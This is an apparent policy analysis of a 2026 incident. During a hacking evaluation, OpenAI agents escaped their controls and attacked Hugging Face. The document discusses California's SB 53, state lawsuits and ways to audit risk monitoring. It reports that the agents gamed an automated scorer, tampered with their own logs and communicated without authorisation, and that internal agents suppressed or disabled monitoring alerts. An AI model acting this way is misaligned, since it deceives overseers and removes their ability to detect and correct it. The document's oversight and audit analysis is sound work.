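Other signs appeared only in records, and nobody had looked for them there. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed training records and found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools during one training run. In a similar review, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. OpenAI had long used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but this monitoring focused on staff's use of coding agents and largely left out research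 workloads. TD Bank's transaction monitoring had a similar gap.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but an alert alone might not have prevented the breach, since staff had already investigated one in June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule on how staff must respond to alerts may therefore matter more than the new software. If the teams that receive a severe alert can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An outsider could check whether they do by comparing the times of alerts and pauses.

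### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI's account of who knew what is mostly unconfirmed, because the outside investigators studied the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the May observations and the days when OpenAI worked out its own role. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

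Those are the main questions for a law about detecting risk. The limits may have been reasonable for a short project on how the models behaved, and the investigators disclosed them. But an independent report can give the impression that someone outside the company has examined its response, and nobody outside had published such an examination by the end of August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to the models and their training data. Investigators would also need access to staff messages and incident tickets to explain the decision of 27 June.

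The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had already found a way to generate answers, as METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. These findings bear directly on whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California.

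### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

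OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. Hugging Face said the attackers had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer, and it does not require an injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after OpenAI's disclosure, concluded that the incident arguably did not meet all the conditions for this kind. The August reports provide more evidence on several of those conditions.

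One condition is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The attempts to tamper with logs and pass off false solutions make this condition much easier to meet.

The deception must also have served to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls, but they did so by exploiting software flaws, and they aimed most of their deception at the automated scorer. OpenAI reports little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and says the tampering it observed never altered the logs its monitors read. A state lawyer could argue that a scorer that checks for cheating is itself a control, and OpenAI could answer that the scorer only marks a test.

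A third condition excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. KQED took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills on assigned targets, not to see whether models would falsify records or attack a real company.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's own report offers some support for the view that the condition was met, describing the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation and as "a critical shift in the security landscape". But a new ability to hack does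 not by itself show that a disaster on that scale has become materially more likely, and the law gives no method for deciding whether it has.

On balance, it was reasonable to conclude that the incident fell outside the definition, although the case for including it became stronger in August. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke 16 days before the two reports came out. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the agents' logs, so the office could not use the act to check the facts on which the deception condition depends.

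New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. A report would also have given California little information. Arnold and Llerena note that these laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which would not have revealed the alerts in June and July. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure. The Hugging Face incident met all three criteria, and a developer can recognise such features before it knows why a model acted as it did.

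A wider definition would also need a clear starting point for the deadline, such as New York's "reasonable belief" test. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the deadline would be 4 August. If they ran from the 27 June alert, it would be 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The reports that might show whether companies are complying are mostly confidential.

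### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

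SB 53 does not directly require a developer to monitor a model during training, so a duty to monitor would fill a gap. The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the June and early July alerts, because those concerned OpenAI's own network. It also seems to exclude the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. A definition limited to outside victims would miss the stage when detection is most useful.

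Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that the added costs could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Limiting the duty to developers above SB 53's existing revenue threshold would remove most of the objection about competition, though a smaller company's model could be just as dangerous.

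Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits. An audit that checked which workloads OpenAI monitored might have found that the monitoring barely covered research workloads.

### Other states open inquiries

Other states turned to older laws while California's emergency office was deciding that it had nothing to receive. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including an agent's notes to itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the attorneys general also asked the company to stop its advanced hacking evaluations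 until it could show that it controlled them responsibly.

The request to preserve records was valuable because the evidence could easily have disappeared. Reconstructing the incident requires the agents' transcripts, alert tickets, staff messages and the exact version of the model. OpenAI says it moved the research model's files to restricted storage, which protects against misuse and might also keep the model available to investigators. SB 53's record-keeping rule covers published documents but not monitoring logs.

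Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and served a subpoena on 24 August as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI's safeguards had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws. The investigation is not a finding that they had. Alabama did not need a special AI law to issue the subpoena, which gave it a stronger way to obtain records than SB 53's incident reports gave California.

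### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's operating company and the foundation that oversees it.

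In California's most important AI case so far, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal bases on its title page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. SB 53, the state's AI law, is not a separate basis for the case, but it could still play a supporting part because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is "unlawful".

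Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight, and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

Some of these allegations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits. Breaking the internal policies would violate the act if they formed part of OpenAI's published framework, and false statements about how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk might also violate it. Bonta has not publicly attributed the choice of laws to SB 53's weaknesses, but the older laws have clear advantages. They do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident or on how OpenAI worded its framework. They also let a court order a company to change its practices, while SB 53's enforcement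 clause provides only for civil penalties.

The complaint and OpenAI's August report differ on how OpenAI discovered the breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the August report, OpenAI gives its own alert of 19 July a larger role, although it needed Hugging Face's help to connect that alert to the attack. Incident tickets and messages from 17 to 20 July should show how much OpenAI had worked out on its own.

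According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of them. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, because most or all of the undisclosed incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, and some may have been trivial. Outsiders can't judge without a common definition and a list of dates.

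Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that description is fair, even a formal investigation had not given the state the internal records it needed. A bank examiner could have requested such records during an ordinary visit, but the state has had to sue to seek them. The lawsuit should help, because the attorney general can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and make its employees testify.

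The complaint also draws on later admissions. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this outside a test by deceiving the company, it would fit SB 53's fourth category better than the Hugging Face attack did, but the state would still have to show increased catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI submitted one.

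Bonta wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices and the removal of the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached, as California courts have sometimes done. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to monitor research models and report failures would probably matter more than the penalties.

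A private lawsuit filed four days earlier relies on the same Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups ask for court orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can sue under the older law. Unlike the attorney general, however, they generally have to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property.

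OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state's lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed technical report, the independent investigation and the company's stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These disclosures support applying the same duties to all developers, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI told the public its tests were under constant oversight when they were not.

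## How an auditor could test risk detection at an AI developer

The dispute over OpenAI depends largely on ordinary records, such as alert tickets, staff messages and duty rosters. An auditor could examine such records every year, without waiting for a model to break into someone's systems. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise these audits, and some developers have tried parts of the proposals. The tests mostly come from accounting and statistics and are much older than the AI industry.

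### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which would indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and take less of what it tells them on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong | Readiness (as of January 2026) and rough cost |
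|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Staff may not follow the documents; the company may have models the auditor never heard of | Already piloted; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample; deliberate concealment | Expected by mid-2026; $1 million or more |
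| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, relevant staff and internal safety messages, with continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on the computing hardware | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

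The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting almost immediately. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's team at Anthropic already has several features of level 2, including long-term access to staff and internal tools.

At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's account of how its staff work, so the audit is of little use for checking a risk detection process. An operating test needs sampled logs, decision records and interviews across several departments, which an audit includes only from level 2 up. Even at level 2, the auditor assumes the company isn't actively lying, so the state would still need whistleblowers and back-checks to catch a company that is lying.

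The paper also describes how an accurate audit of one part of a company can give a wrong picture of the whole. An auditor might carefully test the public version of a model while employees use an internal version with far more permissions. A company might change a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service well but its stored models poorly. An audit that covered only employees' coding agents would have missed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of research workloads.

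Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so its support for auditing is unsurprising. But the paper openly lists what each level would miss, and a regulator could require every audit report to include a similar list.

### An audit team inside the company

Outside auditors leave when their work is finished. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers also have a permanent internal audit team. The team's head, the chief audit executive, would propose an audit plan to the board each year and report the findings directly to the board. Managers in charge of safety or products would then have less opportunity to hide a bad result.

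The team could examine models, the systems around them (such as logging, monitoring and incident response), and how people make decisions about risk. Audits of models go out of date fastest and need the scarcest experts. Audits of decision-making are cheap, but can mislead if used alone. For example, Equifax, an American credit bureau, had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed the known software flaw that attackers used.

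Most of a risk detection process is part of the systems around the models, so many skills from ordinary IT and security audits transfer to it. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 80 days to an audit of incident response and 100 to an audit of the tests for dangerous hacking ability.

The team can judge a control's design from policies and written procedures. To judge whether the control works, it also needs interviews, incident records and often technical logs. If the company withholds these, the team should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

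A developer could hire its own auditors, outsource the work or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the chief audit executive in-house and bringing in outside specialists, which limits how many people see sensitive material. A company can also change its approach as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audits at first, then shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

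One weakness is that internal auditors depend on the company for their pay and careers. Their findings go to the board, which may not act on them, as happened at TD Bank. The proposal does not require the findings to be sent to a regulator. A state could partly fix this by giving the outside auditor a right to every internal audit report and the list of unfinished repairs.

Nobody appears to have tried the whole design at a frontier developer, but outsiders have used some of its access methods. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous purposes, working only from descriptions of the method. Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models under limits on time and volume. Both were reviews of models, so they are weaker precedents for auditing a company's alerts.

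### What California may require

California is still deciding how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, recommends that the state strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Early choices about which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports could shape the system for years.

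The report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and empowering the government to verify their claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI's description is closer to the text of the act. The Carnegie recommendations make most sense as a plan to supply the missing verification.

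The state government went further on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Developers would then no longer write most of their own standard, but a standard written by the state can also be too vague to test.

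### Turning a duty into testable requirements

If the state required developers to "monitor internal use for catastrophic risk", a company could claim to comply by having one engineer look at a dashboard every Friday. The table breaks the rule into five requirements that an auditor could check. Its time limits, and the figures in the audit that follows, are invented.

| Requirement | What the developer must have | How an auditor checks it |
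|---|---|---|
| List of covered systems | Every model, tool and computing environment that staff or AI agents can use, updated weekly | Compare the list with records of computing use and access permissions |
| Alert criteria | Written conditions for raising an alert and rating its severity, with a dated reason for each change | Compare the written conditions with those in the running software |
| Named decision-maker | A person on duty at all times with the power to stop any listed activity | Compare the duty roster with the decisions made, and confirm that the person has the necessary permissions |
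| Time limit for escalation | Someone reads a serious alert within one hour, and the decision-maker acts on it within 24 | Compare times recorded by separate systems |
| Tamper-evident records | A log in which any later change is visible | Recalculate the log's digital fingerprints and compare them with copies held elsewhere |

The last requirement relies on a common technique in which software calculates a short code, called a hash, for each log entry from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Changing one word in an entry changes its hash and every later one. If the company sends the newest hash and the number of entries to an outside body each day, an auditor can later detect an edit or a deletion. The technique protects only what the software recorded, and it can't show that the original entry was true.

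These five requirements let the company choose its software and, to a large extent, the dangers it looks for. That keeps the flexibility that makes management-based regulation attractive, but a company could meet all five with alert criteria that catch very little. The auditor therefore has to test the criteria as well.

### The design test

The auditor starts with the list of covered systems and asks the team that runs the company's computers for an independent record of one week's use. Suppose 200 projects used a model that week and the list covers 170 of them. The company has to add the other 30 or explain why it left them out. The auditor can use computing records much like a bank's ledger, but counting projects is a less reliable check because one large project can matter more than 50 small ones.

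The auditor should next calculate whether the company has enough analysts to read its alerts. If the software raises 600 alerts a week and each takes 20 minutes to read properly, the company needs 200 hours of reading a week. If each analyst can spend 30 hours a week on alerts, that takes about seven analysts. If the company employs only three, the auditor can conclude without reading any alerts that the process can't work as written.

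The auditor also checks who decides how to respond to an alert. A duty manager is a poor choice if their bonus depends on the next release or if they need an executive's permission to stop anything. The auditor then describes a hypothetical serious alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and asks staff to demonstrate each step of the response, including whose phone rings and what happens if nobody answers. These walk-throughs often reveal small faults, such as a contact number that belongs to a former employee.

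Finally, the auditor runs the alert criteria on stored logs from past incidents at the company, and from incidents at other companies that have published enough detail. If the criteria would have missed most of these incidents, the design has failed, and the company should fix it before anyone spends weeks sampling records.

### Following sampled alerts to a decision

For the operating test, suppose the software raised 2,000 serious alerts last year, 40 of them in the most severe category. The auditor reads all 40 and a random sample of 59 from the other 1,960. The auditor draws the sample because the company would be tempted to pick its best-documented files. The auditor also writes down beforehand what counts as a failure: an alert read late, a missing decision, a decision by someone without authority, or no recorded reason.

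An auditor might sample an alert about an AI agent that requested files unrelated to its task at 2:14 a.m. The auditor finds that an analyst opened the alert at 2:40 and escalated it at 3:05, and that the duty manager decided at 3:30 to pause the agent. The auditor then checks the computing system's own records to confirm that the agent was paused, since someone could have marked the ticket "paused" while the agent kept running.

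If all 59 records pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among the 1,960 alerts is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, each randomly chosen record would have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance of all 59 passing would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. With 58 records the chance would be 5.1%, just above the usual 5% cut-off, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports the claim.

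A failure rate just under 5% would still mean more than 90 mishandled alerts a year, so the auditor reads every alert in the most severe category. To support a rate below 1%, the auditor would need 299 records with no failures. If one of the 59 records fails, the auditor can conclude only that the rate is below about 8%. An auditor who expects an occasional failure can plan from the start to sample 93 records, which would support a rate below 5% even with one failure.

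Failures may also be concentrated in a few teams. If the 59 alerts are spread evenly across ten teams, the auditor checks about six from each, and if all six are clean, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above roughly 39% in that team. An auditor with a reason to worry about one team, such as an employee's complaint, should draw a separate sample from it.

A prompt decision can still be a bad one, like OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its hacking test continue. The auditor can check judgement as well as speed by giving a second expert the evidence in each sampled file, without the original decision, and comparing the two decisions. Honest experts will sometimes disagree, so a difference should lead to a closer look and not automatically count as a failure.

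Gomez and colleagues also suggest that the auditor look for cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If several years of minutes contain none, the company may have had no serious problems, or the framework may have no real effect on its decisions. The auditor can usually tell which by reading the warnings staff raised during that time.

### Working back from known incidents

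To test whether the alert log is complete, the auditor has to start with evidence from outside it, because the log doesn't include what the software missed. Accountants looking for unpaid bills do something similar when they start with the goods in a warehouse and search the accounts for each delivery.

At an AI developer, the auditor can collect incidents from employees' reports, complaints by other companies, repair tickets and unexplained computing bills. Suppose these produce 20 incidents that the monitoring should have caught. The auditor searches for each one and finds that:

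- 17 appear in the raw logs;
- 13 of those set off an alert;
- 11 of those reached the decision-maker.

The three incidents missing from the raw logs suggest that some systems were not being recorded. Four others were in the logs but did not meet the alert criteria, and two set off alerts that staff failed to pass on. These problems require more logging, better criteria, and more or better-trained staff, respectively, so the auditor should report all the counts instead of a single score of 11 out of 20.

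With one more figure, the auditor can roughly estimate how many incidents nobody found. Suppose the monitoring found 39 incidents during the year, including those 13. If it catches 13 in every 20, or 65%, then about 60 incidents took place (39 ÷ 0.65). The monitoring and the other sources together found 46, so about 14 went unnoticed. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

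The estimate assumes that an incident people notice is no more likely than any other to set off an alert. But people and software are both more likely to catch conspicuous incidents, so the true number is probably higher. With only 20 incidents, the margin of error is also wide. The company still learns that people and software probably both missed some incidents, which it could not learn from the alert log alone.

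### Planting known cases

A seeded test measures more directly what share of incidents the company misses. The auditor plants harmless records in the monitoring system, made to resemble known kinds of incident, and counts how many the company finds. Many companies do something like this when they send staff fake phishing emails. The analysts don't know about the test, but a few senior people do, so that they can stop it if the response starts to disrupt real work. The auditor keeps a sealed list of the planted records and removes the records afterwards.

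Suppose the auditor plants 60 cases. The software flags 54, and analysts pass 48 of those to the decision-maker in time, so the whole process detects 80% of the planted cases. Another 60 similar cases might have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical formula, gives a 95% range of about 68% to 88% for the true rate.

The range matters if the state sets a minimum detection rate. A company that must find 90% of cases has fairly clearly failed, since 90% lies above the whole range. If the minimum is 75%, which lies inside the range, the test can't show whether the company met it. If the auditor planted 240 cases and the company found 192, the rate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%. That leaves a little doubt, because the range still includes 75%. A regulator should therefore decide how small a shortfall it needs to detect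 before choosing the number of cases.

An average can also hide a serious gap. If the 60 cases consist of 12 each of five kinds, the company might find 12, 12, 11, 10 and 3. The total is still 48, but the company misses three-quarters of the last kind, which may be the most dangerous.

A seeded test measures detection only of known risks, because somebody has to think of a kind of incident before planting it. The statistical range doesn't account for this limit, since it covers only chance variation in which cases the auditor planted. A monitoring system could find all 60 planted cases and still miss a new kind of behaviour. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured searches by skilled testers essential for finding new kinds of failure. An auditor could also have people read raw logs from randomly chosen hours, without a checklist, and add whatever they find to the next year's planted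 cases.

METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic looked for gaps in the monitoring, whereas a seeded test produces a detection rate that a regulator can compare from year to year. A developer would benefit from both.

### Secrets, security and cost

Most of the evidence in this audit is tickets, rosters and timestamps, which reveal little about how to build a model, so auditors would see few of the trade secrets that developers may object to sharing. The alert criteria and seeded test results are more sensitive, because an attacker could use them.

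Companies already share confidential files during mergers by letting a small group read them in a "clean room", a closed environment from which nobody can copy anything. Gomez and colleagues would let general auditors read policies through ordinary company systems and admit only technical specialists to the clean room. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects the model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer, though only on small systems outside normal service. The auditor's working papers can stay on the developer's premises as long as a second examiner can go back to them later, just as the back-checks in Gujarat required someone to return to the same chimney.

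Companies will still refuse to share some evidence with auditors, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because refusing suits them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. The company would then have to either share the evidence or accept a worse report.

The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports under Illinois's law could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers confidential. Regulators would want audits to guide them in this way, but an audit will miss difficult findings if companies route them through their lawyers. A legislature could exclude the required audit from privilege and, in return, offer a safe harbour for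 faults that the company fixes on time.

Cost is a weaker objection. A level 2 audit costing $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the state laws, and a far smaller share for a leading developer. If tracing an alert takes two hours, one person can trace 59 alerts in about three weeks. The larger burden may be the time engineers spend finding records and answering questions, so an auditor should get as much evidence as possible directly from the logs.

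### Rules that age and numbers that invite gaming

Frontier developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so a yearly audit may describe models that the company has replaced two or three times. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for slow-changing matters such as who makes decisions, automatic checks for fast-changing systems, and a quick review, lasting six to eight weeks, after an unexpected event. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's conclusion expire when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance because the company has given its agents a new tool.

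The law can stay current longer if it names tasks and leaves the techniques to a standard that experts revise. The five requirements above would still apply if a developer replaced all its monitoring software. But Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable companies. Khan points to the ordinary safeguards of American rule-making, which require an agency to publish a proposed change, take comments and give reasons. Those safeguards take time, so a state might reserve them for changes to the requirements and let auditors update the planted cases much faster.

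Companies will change their behavior in response to any metric used to pass or fail them. Analysts who must close alerts within a day may close them too quickly. A team that knows which cases the auditor will plant can tune its software to find those and little else. Software that flags everything will find all 60 planted cases but produce more false alarms than analysts can handle.

An auditor can limit gaming by pairing measures so that improving one tends to worsen the other. A detection rate should be reported with the number of false alarms, and a figure for speed with the share of decisions that a second expert disputed. The planted cases should be new each year and unknown to the team that writes the alert criteria. A company could still game the measures, but running a decent process will probably be the easiest way to do well on all of them at once.

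### Who is qualified, and who decides

The shortage of auditors is the hardest practical problem. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan argues that there is no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI, and that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Private assessors make sense when a government has too many companies to examine itself. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government examiners might be quicker to set up and more independent.

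This argument is persuasive for a first round of audits. The government would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries and hire some people who recently worked for them, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest too. Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private assessors could be reasonable if the number of audits grows. The worked audit also needs fewer rare experts than Khan suggests. Experienced IT auditors can check the list of systems, trace alerts and recalculate hashes, while a few AI specialists judge the alert criteria, design the planted cases and review disputed decisions.

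Someone has to decide who is qualified to carry out these audits. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) points out that the White House accord calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality checks. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from such rules. But the accord does leave these questions open, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

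California has started to fill that gap. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported on 11 September that Governor Newsom had signed two laws. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety. Before the signing, California Assembly staff described a plan for a commission that would write the assessment standards, set procedures for suspending auditors, and designate some auditors to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum.

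A register keeps out people with no relevant skills, but a well-qualified auditor can still do careless work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. They want a significant share of its board to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want alternatives to letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the Gujarat trial supports this change.

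The accrediting body could run its own seeded test by giving auditors applying for accreditation the records of an invented company, with 30 faults hidden among several hundred alerts, and counting how many each auditor finds. It could repeat the test every few years with new records and publish the results, so that regulators could choose auditors on more than price and reputation.
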